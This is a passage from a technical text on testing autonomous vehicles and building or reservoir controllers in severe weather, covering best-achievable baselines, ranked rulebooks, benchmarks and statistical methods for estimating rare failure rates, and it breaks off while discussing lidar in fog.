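Without the baseline, a tester can easily misjudge which failure is worse. Suppose a controller obeys the evening cap but never preheats. At −11 °C the house drops to 18.5 °C, and at −6 °C it drops to 19.2 °C. An ordinary search for the lowest robustness value would report the −11 °C run as worse. But in a long spell at −11 °C, even the best controller that obeys the cap lets the house drop to 18.6 °C, so this controller did only 0.1 °C worse. At −6 °C a better controller would have met both requirements, so only the −6 °C failure indicates a fault in the controller.

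A search can therefore target either poor choices by the controller or conflicts between objectives. The search for poor choices looks for weather with the largest gap between the best achievable value and the controller's value. Objectives conflict in weather where the best achievable value is below zero. Searching for that weather doesn't involve the controller, so the results remain valid when the software changes.

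For the flooded road, the requirements are to stop before the water and not to be hit from behind. Suppose both vehicles travel at v metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the driver behind follows h seconds back and takes 1.5 seconds to react. The shortest distance from the water at which the robotaxi can start braking and meet both requirements is:

v²/8 + (1.5 − h) × v

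If h is 1.5 seconds or more, the second term is zero. At 40 mph with a lorry one second behind, the robotaxi needs 49 metres to meet both requirements by braking. If it detects the water 60 metres away and still drives in, it has made a poor choice. If it detects the water only 45 metres away, it can't meet both by braking, though it may be able to change lanes.

At 30 mph the required distance is only 29 metres, so a robotaxi that had slowed in the heavy rain could have stopped safely from 45 metres. The controller's earlier choice of speed created the conflict. A test that starts when the water comes into view would not evaluate that choice, so both the run and the baseline have to start earlier.

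The baseline is usually harder to calculate for driving. Finding a safe path with planning software proves that the failure was avoidable, but the software may miss a safe path that exists, so the tester can't yet call the requirements impossible if it finds none.

### Hindsight makes conflicts disappear

Comparing a controller with a baseline that knows the future can be unfair. Suppose a reservoir is full when forecasters warn of a storm. If the storm hits, it will bring 30 million cubic metres more water than the river below can safely carry. The operator can release water in advance, but if the storm misses, the town will have less to drink in summer.

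With hindsight, the objectives don't conflict. The best operator would have released 30 million cubic metres if the storm hit, since the rain would refill the reservoir, and nothing if it missed. But an operator who has only a forecast with a 50% chance of rain does face a conflict. A tester therefore needs a second baseline, the best expected result achievable with the information available at the time. The gap between the two baselines measures the value of a better forecast.

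*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in driving. The software it describes edits a traffic scene so that another vehicle creates a danger, for example by cutting in. It also generates a path for the car under test that avoids a crash, to show that the crash is avoidable and a failure would therefore be meaningful. The rules for this path cannot use the other vehicle's movements until the dangerous manoeuvre begins. In one cut-in, the car under test keeps to its original path until shortly after the manoeuvre begins, then brakes at 2.8 metres per second squared, well within an ordinary car's ability.

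Some test methods discard scenarios that no controller could pass. *SPHINX* (2026) excludes those in which a crash is unavoidable, such as when another vehicle is forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) used language models to direct two cars around a simulated car on autopilot, and 91% of 4,493 runs ended in a crash. Because the two cars were trying to cause a collision, the crash rate alone is weak evidence about the autopilot, so the method also labels which crashes were avoidable. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes the tension between pushing a system to its limits and not rejecting a safe one.

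Discarding every scenario that no controller could pass would also remove the conflicts between objectives. A car that cannot avoid a crash can still brake to reduce the impact. Testers can keep plausible scenarios of this kind in a separate set and judge the controller by how much harm it prevented.

### Pareto fronts and shadow prices

The reservoir operator has a range of reasonable choices. Suppose that releasing E million cubic metres in advance leaves (30 − E)² homes flooded if the storm hits:

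| Released in advance (million m³) | Homes flooded if the storm hits | Water lost if it misses (million m³) | Homes saved by releasing one million more | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 59 | 900 |
| 10 | 400 | 10 | 39 | 600 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 19 | 500 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 600 |

These results lie on a *Pareto front*, the set of results in which improving one objective would make another worse. If an operator released 10 million cubic metres too late and flooded 600 homes, that result would not be on the front, because releasing the same water earlier would have flooded only 400. The late release is a mistake however one weighs homes against drinking water, but choosing between points on the front requires a value judgement.

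The fourth column approximates a *shadow price*, the improvement in one objective from relaxing another by a small amount. Releasing the first million cubic metres saves 59 homes, but after 20 million, releasing another million saves only 19. A tester can use the shadow price to find difficult conditions. In the house without a power cap, an extra kilowatt of heating capacity has no benefit above −12 °C, because the pump already has capacity to spare. Below −12 °C, the same kilowatt would eventually make the house 4 °C warmer, so the shadow price jumps from zero to 4 °C per kilowatt where the conflict begins.

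Shadow prices apply only to small changes, and their units make them hard to compare across systems. Judging whether 19 homes per million cubic metres is a more severe conflict than 4 degrees per kilowatt requires deciding how much each is worth.

The last column of the table shows how a single weighted score can mislead. The score is the number of flooded homes plus 20 for each million cubic metres of water lost. Releasing 10 million cubic metres and releasing 30 million both score 600, although the first risks flooding 400 homes and the second floods none but may leave the town short of water. A test report that gave only the score would hide this difference, and could also hide a software update that moved the controller from one choice to the other.

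### Peak and typical weeks in a building benchmark

Engineers who test heating and cooling controllers can use standard difficult periods from BOPTEST, a public set of simulated buildings. Blum, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies*, describe how it selects them:

- A *peak* period is centred on the day with the highest heating or cooling load in any 15 minutes of the year.
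- A *typical* period is centred on an ordinary day. BOPTEST takes the highest 15-minute load of each day, finds the median, and picks the day closest to it from below.
- A *mixed* period is centred on the day that maximises (H + C) − |H − C|, where H and C are the day's heating and cooling loads. This expression is twice the smaller load, so the day must need plenty of both.

Each two-week test follows a one-week warm-up with the building's standard controller. For a simulated house in Brussels with a 15-kilowatt heat pump, the peak period is 17 to 31 January and the typical one is 19 April to 3 May. The house must stay between 21 and 24 °C when the family is in, and between 15 and 30 °C when they are out.

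BOPTEST reports discomfort in kelvin-hours, so a room that is one degree too cold for an hour adds 1 to the total. It reports cost, energy use, emissions, air quality and computing time separately. Blum and colleagues chose not to combine these measures into a single score, because it is up to the owner and occupants to decide whether a saving is worth some discomfort.

In the January period, with separate day and night electricity prices, a controller that used forecasts to plan up to 48 hours ahead cut discomfort by up to 90.8% and cost by up to 27.2% compared with the standard controller. Because both improved, the standard controller was not on the Pareto front, and its discomfort in the coldest weeks was partly due to poor control. The forecasting controller did better partly by warming the house before the temperature requirement rose in the morning. Prices affected the results less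 in January than in April because the controller could shift little of its heating without making the house uncomfortable.

These results are probably better than a real house would achieve, because the planner had perfect forecasts. BOPTEST had only one typical year of weather for each building, so its peak period contains the hardest day of an ordinary year rather than a once-in-50-years cold spell. Because BOPTEST picks the day by its highest 15-minute load, it could choose a day with a brief surge in heating instead of one in the middle of a long frost.

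A November 2025 release added a large office to the benchmark, according to IBPSA (2025), the building simulation association behind it. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) still uses the same January and April periods for the Brussels house and reports cost and discomfort separately.

Some controllers have an explicit limit on how much comfort they may give up. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) presents a controller that trades comfort violations for energy savings. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) lets residents set a budget in kelvin-hours, and its tests include BOPTEST and an occupied house in Switzerland. A budget helps a tester because it turns a vague preference into a requirement. But ten kelvin-hours could mean one degree too cold for ten hours or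 ten degrees too cold for one hour, so the tester should also set a minimum temperature.

### Ranking the objectives

A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy developed the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule scores how badly a run violated it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit. For collisions, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to people, so braking still lowers the score when a car can't avoid hitting someone.

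One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, the other run violates some higher-ranked rule more. Censi and colleagues deliberately define no category for impossible situations. If every outcome is terrible, the controller must "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option".

Engineers can leave some rules unranked. In one example, a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more space. If getting past the obstacle ranks highest, stopping is the worst choice. If engineers haven't ranked staying in the lane against leaving space, neither way of passing is better. Squeezing past becomes the best option if they rank the lane rule higher, and crossing the boundary does if they rank space higher.

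A search program needs a single number to compare runs. Chang, Xu and colleagues, in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, use an *error value*. Each rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of lower-ranked rules, and the error value is the sum of the weights of all the rules that the run violated. For the flooded road, a rulebook might be:

| Rule, from highest to lowest | Weight |
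|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 8 |
| Stay out of water deeper than 5 cm | 4 |
| Stay in the lane | 2 |
| Keep making progress | 1 |

A car that drives into the water and gets stuck violates the second and fourth rules, for an error value of 5. One that stops in front of the lorry and is hit scores 9. Because the weights are powers of two, violating one rule always counts for more than violating all the rules below it combined. Each error value also comes from only one combination of violations, so you can tell from it which rules the car broke, unlike with the reservoir's combined score.

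The error value does not reflect how badly a run violated each rule. A collision with a lorry adds 8 whether it happens at 2 mph or 40 mph, and water 6 centimetres deep counts the same as water 60 centimetres deep. Testers should therefore also report the size of each violation. If engineers leave two rules unranked, the error value may still rank one above the other, because it counts how many rules lie below each.

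### Searching with several objectives

*Multi-objective falsification* looks for conditions in which the controller violates as many high-priority rules as possible. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha et al. (2021) use rulebooks to compare counterexamples and prefer those that are worse on higher-ranked rules. A counterexample replaces the worst one found so far only if the rulebook can rank the two, which is not always possible.

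A simpler approach joins all the requirements with "and". *Unified Search for Multi Requirement Falsification for Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) does this so that one simulation can test many requirements. This avoids redundant computation, but the result doesn't distinguish a minor violation from a serious one.

Chang, Xu and colleagues' method divides the range of each condition into five parts. After each run, it adds the error value to a total for each part it sampled. It then favours parts with a high average error and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. In eight of ten comparisons, this method found more severe violations on average than an improved version of Viswanadha's method.

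The ranking of the rules can also change during a run. In one scenario, the car has to cross the centreline to get past an obstacle blocking its lane. Staying in the lane ranks above avoiding the obstacle until the car gets close, when the order reverses. The search found violations in 31.3% of runs in the approach to the obstacle, compared with 5.7% when the two rules had equal rank throughout.

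Weather could change a ranking in the same way. A car on dry asphalt might reasonably follow another a little more closely to avoid blocking a junction, but on ice it should keep its distance. To test this, the tester has to make the road freeze during the run and check whether the controller changes its priorities soon enough.

### ScenicRules: 19 rules, but no weather

The *ScenicRules* benchmark (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete public test of ranked driving objectives. Its 19 rules cover collisions, staying on the road, distances to other road users, speed, progress and comfort. Engineers can rank them in groups, with collisions near the top and comfort at the bottom.

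The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, such as turning at a junction, and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. For each scenario, a search ran 30 variations on each of two driving agents. One follows a given path using hand-written rules, and the other learned to drive by trial and error in a simulator. The table shows how many different combinations of rules each agent violated:

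| Scenarios | Hand-written agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 168 | 205 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 291 | 350 |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | 144 | 100 |
| Near-accidents, with pedestrians or cyclists | 32 | 40 |

Chang and colleagues take these combinations as evidence of trade-offs between rules. One pair of runs supports this. In both, a car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns across its path. In one run the car hits the vehicle, and in the other it swerves and avoids the collision but leaves the road.

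This evidence is weak for most of the other combinations, because a bad driver can violate many rules at once without being forced to. The learned agent violated at least one rule in 96.9% of the common runs with vehicles only, even though these runs represent ordinary driving. ScenicRules has no best-achievable baseline, so nobody can tell how many of its hundreds of combinations came from conflicts rather than poor driving. The counts also depend on the number of runs, and there were far fewer near-accident runs than common ones.

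The error value is more informative about the agents' priorities. In near-accidents involving only vehicles, each agent violated at least one rule in over 96% of runs. But the hand-written agent's average error value was 0.470 of the maximum, compared with 0.252 for the learned agent, so the hand-written agent broke more rules or more important ones.

ScenicRules' scenario generator covers the types of road user, their manoeuvres and their positions, and the example programs vary speeds, distances and braking force, but the benchmark does not vary the weather. Yet in one of the real incidents that Chang and colleagues use to introduce it, a Tesla crossed into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They describe this as putting passenger comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. Crossing would be a poor choice under their usual ranking if the puddle were shallow, but it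 could be the safest option if the water were deep enough to carry the car away. A weather version of the benchmark would therefore have to include water depth in both its rules and its scenarios.

### A wrongly ranked hazard at Waymo

Priorities can also be wrong in a system already on public roads. In its recall over motorway construction zones, Waymo said the system may have had the wrong priorities or may have failed to recognise the zone. Its report to NHTSA lists the incidents that led to the recall.

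In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted motorway driving until it had improved how it informed its cars of closures and how they responded. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and resumed it on 25 June, after it had begun installing the new software.

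Waymo did not say what the other hazards were or how many of the cars had recognised the construction zone. A tester could tell the two faults apart by running each scenario twice, with and without another hazard, such as a vehicle braking sharply ahead. A car that enters the closed lane in both runs probably hasn't recognised the zone. If it enters only when the other hazard is present, the fault is more likely to be in its priorities, and the tester can check the logs to see whether the car had detected the cones. The runs should include rain and low sun, because poor visibility could make detection of the cones less certain while the other hazard remains easy to detect.

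The best-achievable baseline matters here too, because the car may not have had to choose between the hazards. If it could have braked safely in its own lane, changing how it ranks them would solve only part of the problem.

### When people disagree about the ranking

People disagree about how to rank the rules in a rulebook, which is a serious objection to using one. Chang and colleagues compared their default ranking with human judgements of driving in 92 scenarios, in which people had chosen between pairs of possible paths. The ranking matched the overall human preference 80.9% of the time, close to the rate of about 84% for a typical individual, so a perfect score was not realistic. But two rankings could each reach 80.9% and still differ on the rare cases that matter most in a flood.

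The best ranking also depended on the scenario. When several pedestrians came close to a car, the default ranking favoured swerving to give them more room. Most people preferred the car to keep a steady course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Letting the order of the rule groups vary by scenario raised agreement with human judgements to 86%, though some increase was inevitable because the software chose each order to fit those judgements.

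On power grids too, whether planners can cut off customers to keep the grid stable depends on context. NERC's temperature standard normally allows it only after the grid has lost a component.

The definition of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues counted a car as on the wrong side of the road only if its centre crossed the line, instead of any part of it, the preferred path changed in 69 of the comparisons.

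A strict ranking can also give absurd results. Driving in rain always carries some risk of a collision, so a car that always puts avoiding collisions above making progress would never leave the depot in rain. Engineers can avoid this by treating risks below a threshold as zero, but people can then dispute where to set it.

Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulations, based on public debate, should set the priorities. One of their examples shows why a company shouldn't decide alone. A car has to hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle, and the rulebook makes it choose the collision for which it would not be at fault. That protects the company from liability but might not minimise injuries.

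Testers can still judge many failures before anyone settles the ranking. Suppose half the experts would put avoiding collisions first on the flooded road, and the other half would put staying out of deep water first. The error values are:

| What the car does | Collisions ranked first | Deep water ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in its lane and the lorry hits it | 9 | 5 |
| Drives into the water and gets stuck | 5 | 9 |
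| Pulls onto a dry verge and stops | 3 | 3 |

If there is a dry verge, both groups agree that the car should use it rather than drive into the water. Their disagreement matters only if the verge is blocked or also flooded. A tester can score every run under each group's ranking and send the regulator only the scenarios in which the best action changes.

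## Estimating how often the controller fails in rare conditions

Finding a failure proves that it can happen but gives little idea of how often it will. In the falsification competition, for example, a language model broke the AT1 speed requirement on its first attempt, but random inputs almost never break it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that safe deployment of AI agents depends on how often a catastrophic event might occur, not on whether it can.

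### Splitting the rate by regime

A controller's overall failure rate is a sum over regimes:

overall rate = Σ (exposure to the regime × failure rate within it)

Suppose a fleet spends 0.1% of its driving hours in floods, and its cars fail in 5% of those hours. In all other weather, they fail once in 100,000 hours.

| Regime | Exposure | Failure rate per hour | Contribution per 100,000 hours | Share of failures |
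|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 0.1% | 5% | 5.0 | 83% |
| All other weather | 99.9% | 0.001% | 1.0 | 17% |

Halving the failure rate in ordinary weather would prevent 8% of all failures, while halving it in floods would prevent 42%.

An operator can also reduce failures by reducing exposure. If suspending the service before forecast storms removed 80% of the flood hours, floods would contribute one failure per 100,000 hours instead of five. This assumes the failure rate in the remaining flood hours stays at 5%, but it could well rise, because most of those hours would come from sudden floods like the one in Atlanta.

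### The cost of plain sampling

*Plain sampling*, also called Monte Carlo sampling, draws conditions as often as they really occur and counts the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the number of independent runs needed for a relative standard error ε is:

n = (1 − p) / (p × ε²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. At a minute per run, one computer would take 190 years. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a failure ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs.

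Estimating the failure rate separately for each weather regime can greatly reduce the number of simulated hours needed. If the car fails in 5% of flood hours, 1,900 simulated flood hours are enough to estimate that rate with a relative standard error of 10%. If one hour in 1,000 has a flood, a tester who sampled from all weather would need about 1.9 million hours to get that many flood hours.

### When there are no failures

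If a controller fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n independent runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is three divided by the American death rate they used, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

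The rule gives very different limits for different regimes. If a fleet drives 100,000 hours without a failure, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is 3 per 100,000 hours. But only 100 of those hours are in floods, so the limit for floods is 3% an hour. In the earlier example, the failure rate in floods must be below 1% an hour for floods to cause no more failures than other weather. Showing this takes 300 flood hours without a failure, and the fleet would have to drive 300,000 hours in total to get them.

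A tester who makes a separate claim for each of 20 regimes also needs a stricter rule. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64%. Using 6/n instead of 3/n lowers that chance to about 5%.

Runs simulated from the same storm are not independent. Suppose a controller fails every run in 5% of storms and never fails in the others, perhaps because it cannot recognise muddy water. A tester who simulates one recorded storm 300 times with different traffic has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three would then wrongly put the failure rate at no more than 1%.

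A common approximation for the number of independent runs that such a set is worth is:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per storm and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs from the same storm. With 300 runs from six storms and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is only 28, and the limit rises from 1% to 11%. A tester who has seen no failures can't measure ρ and has to assume a value. The cautious choice is 1, which counts each storm as a single run. Six storms show only that the failure rate is at most 39%. (With so few runs, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better than 3/n.)

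The rule also applies only when conditions are drawn at random according to their real frequencies within the regime. If a falsification tool finds no failure in 300 attempts, those attempts don't count as 300 random draws, and most of them may have tested only a small part of the range.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* tests severe conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for this. If conditions x have real probability p(x) and the tester draws them with probability q(x), each failing run has a weight:

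w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. Here is an invented example with 1,000 simulated storms:

| Storm | Real share | Test runs | Weight | Failures | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light or moderate | 99% | 200 | 4.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy | 0.99% | 400 | 0.02475 | 4 | 0.099 |
| Violent | 0.01% | 400 | 0.00025 | 120 | 0.030 |

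The car failed in 12.4% of the test runs, but its estimated failure rate is 0.129 / 1,000, or about one in 7,800 storms. The four failures in heavy rain contribute more than three times as much to this estimate as the 120 in violent rain.

A few of the 124 failures have most of the total weight, which makes the estimate less precise. The square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights is 6.8, so the estimate is about as precise as one from seven equally weighted failures, with a standard error of about 38% of its value. Plain sampling would still need about 52,000 runs to match this precision.

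The 200 runs in light and moderate storms are the weak point of the estimate, because a single failure among them would have raised it almost 40-fold. By the rule of three, after 200 runs without a failure, the failure rate in such storms could still be as high as 1.5%, over 100 times the overall estimate. A tester should therefore not move too many runs from common weather to rare weather.

Weights are harder to control when conditions change during a run. If the tester draws a new gust or sensor error every second, the weight of a 60-second run is the product of 60 ratios. If every ratio is 0.8 in one run and 0.9 in another, the second run counts almost 1,200 times as much. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that earlier methods do not scale to long runs.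 In their method, the distribution of the next disturbance depends on the current state of the simulation, so the tester can draw unusual disturbances mainly when they are more likely to cause a failure.

### Missing a second failure region

An importance-sampling estimate can be precise but badly wrong. Suppose the daily outdoor temperatures at a building follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C. The controller fails on days above 42 °C, when it can't cool the rooms, and on days below −14 °C, when its heat pump cuts out. The tester knows only about the hot-weather failures, so she draws 1,000 test days from a bell curve centred on 42 °C.

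About half of her runs fail. After weighting, she estimates the probability of failure at about 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of only 7%. The true probability is 138 in 100,000, because days below −14 °C are much more common than days above 42 °C. Her estimate is 44 times too low, and the chance that any of her test days was cold enough to reveal the mistake is about one in a billion.

Arief and colleagues prove more generally that when the sampling distribution misses a failure region, the calculated error can look acceptable even though the estimate is systematically too low. Running more tests from the same distribution makes the low estimate look more certain.

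The remedy is to draw test conditions from a mixture of distributions, with one centred on the most likely conditions in each failure region, but the tester still has to know where those regions are. Arief and colleagues' method trains a neural network to draw a boundary around the failures, and makes the boundary too wide so that the estimate is an upper limit on the failure rate. But its guarantee of missing no failures assumes that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. A car that stops for 50 centimetres of water but drives into 20 centimetres would break that assumption.

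### Letting software choose the conditions

The *cross-entropy method*, which the TaxiNet researchers used to search for failures, can also estimate how likely failures are. Software runs a batch of tests, keeps the worst (often 1% to 20%) and fits a new distribution to them. It draws the next batch from that distribution and repeats the process until enough runs fail, then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of failure.

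The method can miss a failure region just as a person can. Suppose the building gets gradually less comfortable on hotter days, but the heat pump stops without warning at −14 °C. If the first batch has 100 days drawn from the real climate, there is an 87% chance that none of them is that cold. In that case, the worst days in the batch will be hot ones, and the method will shift each later batch further towards hot weather.

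*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a method that adapts a mixture of distributions instead of a single one, so it can cover several failure regions. In numerical examples, the method was accurate for probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000.

*Multilevel splitting*, also called subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. For the flooded road, it might work like this:

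1. Simulate 1,000 storms at their real frequencies and record how far from the water the car stops.
2. Keep the 100 runs in which it stopped closest. Suppose these were all within 12 metres.
3. Copy these runs and change each copy slightly, favouring likely conditions and rejecting changes that make the car stop more than 12 metres away, until there are 1,000 runs again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with shorter distances until a tenth of the runs end in the water.

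With six levels, each with a probability of about 0.1, the failure probability is about 0.1^6, or one in a million. If the runs at each level were independent, a 10% standard error would take about 32,000 runs in total instead of 100 million. The real number is higher because the copies resemble each other, so the runs aren't independent.

Splitting works poorly if failures do not follow from near misses. A car that fails to detect the water drives straight in, but in slightly different light it might detect the water early and stop 30 metres away. Step 2 would discard that run, and the method might never find the failure that a small change in the light would cause.

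In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests driving systems, practitioners reported using techniques similar to splitting in their own testing. They named scenarios with many variables as the main difficulty.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way a controller could fail. A reinforcement learning program adds a disturbance at each moment, such as an error in the measured position of another vehicle. The program receives a higher reward for more likely disturbances and a penalty if the run ends without a failure.

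*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes testing a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The tests found several kinds of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. The method produces examples of likely failures but does not estimate how often they occur.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried adaptive stress testing on planning software for self-driving lorries from Torc Robotics. Another vehicle cut in front of the lorry, and the test program added errors to that vehicle's measured position. The lorry had no collisions in 2,000 runs with errors drawn at random, but crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs with adaptive stress testing.

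The researchers also tried *diffusion-based failure sampling*, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of runs. Only about 3% of 300 runs produced collisions, but these were more varied than those from adaptive stress testing, which tended to repeat the same pattern, and they resulted from much more likely errors.

Both programs were designed to cause a crash, so neither percentage is a failure rate. Only the random runs give an upper bound on the rate, which is 0.15% by the rule of three. That bound depends on the assumed sensor errors, which Warner and colleagues set at the maximum for an acceptable sensor rather than measuring them on a real one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* warns that some studies report failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

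Warner and colleagues also checked which of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling the lorry could have avoided. In four, it would have had to brake harder than physically possible, so they blamed the planner for only the other five. A failure rate for a flood regime should likewise separate failures caused by poor choices from those that no choice could have prevented.

The experiment did not vary the weather. A tester could extend it by measuring how much the position errors grow in rain or spray, and then repeating the runs with the larger errors.

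### Part-X and its bounds

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) estimates the *falsification volume*, the share of a range of test conditions that leads to failure. It divides the range into boxes and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values in each one. If the model predicts with enough confidence that a whole box passes or fails, Part-X labels it. Otherwise, it splits the box and runs more tests there.

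This share is calculated as if all conditions in the range were equally likely, so it is not a real-world frequency. Suppose a car fails whenever more than 60 millimetres of rain falls in an hour, and the test range is 10 to 100 millimetres. The falsification volume is 44%, but on the rainfall curve fitted earlier, an hour that wet occurs in only about one year in 41. To estimate a frequency, a tester has to weight each box by how often its conditions occur.

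Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 with a system that steers it away from the ground, varying the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. From 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that between 0.067% and 0.070% of these starting orientations led to failure, while the same total number of random runs gave a range about eight times wider. From 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a failure. Part-X gave an upper limit on the failure rate of 8.8 in a million, only slightly better than the 12 in a million that the rule of three gives for the 250,000 random runs.

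The results in the 2026 falsification competition were much less convincing. Khandait and colleagues publish 95% bounds from Part-X but no detailed analysis of them. The competition's random sampling provides a check, because a method that finds its first failure after 74 runs on average is probably sampling a range in which about 1 in 74 inputs fails. The table makes this comparison for the restricted version of the contest, in which the rules set the same input ranges for every tool:

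| Requirement | Failing share implied by random sampling | Part-X's 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|
| AT52: no shift out of second gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| CCx: all gaps between five cars stay above 7.5 | 0.07% | 0 to 0 |
| AT54: no shift out of fourth gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT2: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 5.3% | 12% to 28% |
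| AT6a: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 35 for 4 seconds | 0.6% | 5.8% to 19% |
| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 seconds | Under 0.02% | 0 to 0.06% |

Part-X's upper bound of zero for AT52 and CCx cannot be right, because Part-X found violations of all six requirements in all ten of its trials. If the robustness value changes smoothly around a failing input, as Part-X assumes, slightly different inputs must also fail, so the failing share is above zero, though small. For AT52, it is not very small. For AT2 and AT6a, the bounds are too high.

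Part-X also reported bounds of zero for CC4, a requirement on the gap between the last two cars, after finding no violation in ten trials. CRLFal, the reinforcement learning tool, found violations in eight of its ten trials. An assessor who relied on Part-X's bounds would have had false confidence in that controller.

One possible reason is the number of inputs. The F-16 test had three, while the five-car model has 40 (20 throttle settings and 20 brake settings). Part-X had only 2,000 simulations per trial to build its models. Pedrielli and colleagues listed scaling to more inputs as future work. Part-X's division into boxes may still help engineers decide where to test next, but its bounds should not be used to support a safety claim until they agree with random sampling on problems of similar size.

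*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives error guarantees for importance-sampling estimates made from a limited number of runs. It also maps the failing conditions, so a tester can judge how much of the failure region the samples reached.

### One average or a rate for each regime

A single average is useful for comparing a fleet with human drivers or checking it against a legal limit. It also makes it harder for a company to publicise only its results from the best weather. But two controllers with the same average can behave very differently.

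Suppose version A is the controller from the start of this section. Version B fails in only 2% of flood hours but four times as often as A in other weather. The table gives failures per 100,000 hours in three cities:

| Share of hours in floods | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.1% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.3% | 16.0 | 10.0 |

The average from the middle city alone doesn't show that A is better for the dry city and B for the wet one. An operator who has the rates for each regime can recalculate the average for any city, or for a future climate with more floods.

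Separate rates are less precise, because dividing the tests among many regimes leaves few in each. A company could also divide its regimes so finely that every limit is too wide to reveal a problem. Testers can avoid this by choosing the regimes before they see the results and reporting the number of independent storms behind each rate.

The average also doesn't show how failures cluster. If 3,000 cars run version A day and night in the middle city, they will average about four failures a day. But most days will have one or none, and there will be about 150 in an hour of flooding across the whole city, which could overwhelm the support staff.

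## Simulated weather, test tracks and seasonal road trials

A failure rate calculated from simulated storms is only as accurate as the simulated rain. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead testers. If the simulator is easier than reality, the controller passes tests that it would fail on a real road, which gives *false confidence*. If the simulator's errors cause failures, testers get *false alarms*, and engineers spend time on problems that won't occur in real driving.

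Testers can reduce both risks by replacing parts of the simulation with real ones:

| Setting | What is real | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | The driving software | Weather, sensors and tyres are all models |
| Recorded data with weather added | The scene, recorded in clear weather | The added weather is a model, and the controller's actions change nothing |
| Hardware in the loop | A part such as the onboard computer or a camera | The surroundings are usually still a model |
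| Vehicle in the loop | The moving vehicle | Some or all of the sensor data is simulated |
| Rain or fog hall | The droplets and the sensors | Short distances and low speeds |
| Test track | The vehicle, the road and sometimes the weather | Few runs, with staged traffic |
| Public road in season | Everything | Testers cannot choose or repeat the weather |

Companies use these names loosely. A "hardware in the loop" test might include a real camera at one company but only a real computer at another, so a test report should list which parts were real.

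### Rain and fog in the air

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the time their echoes take to return. Fog weakens the echoes from objects and also produces echoes of its own. The share of an echo that survives uniform fog is:

e^(−2αr)

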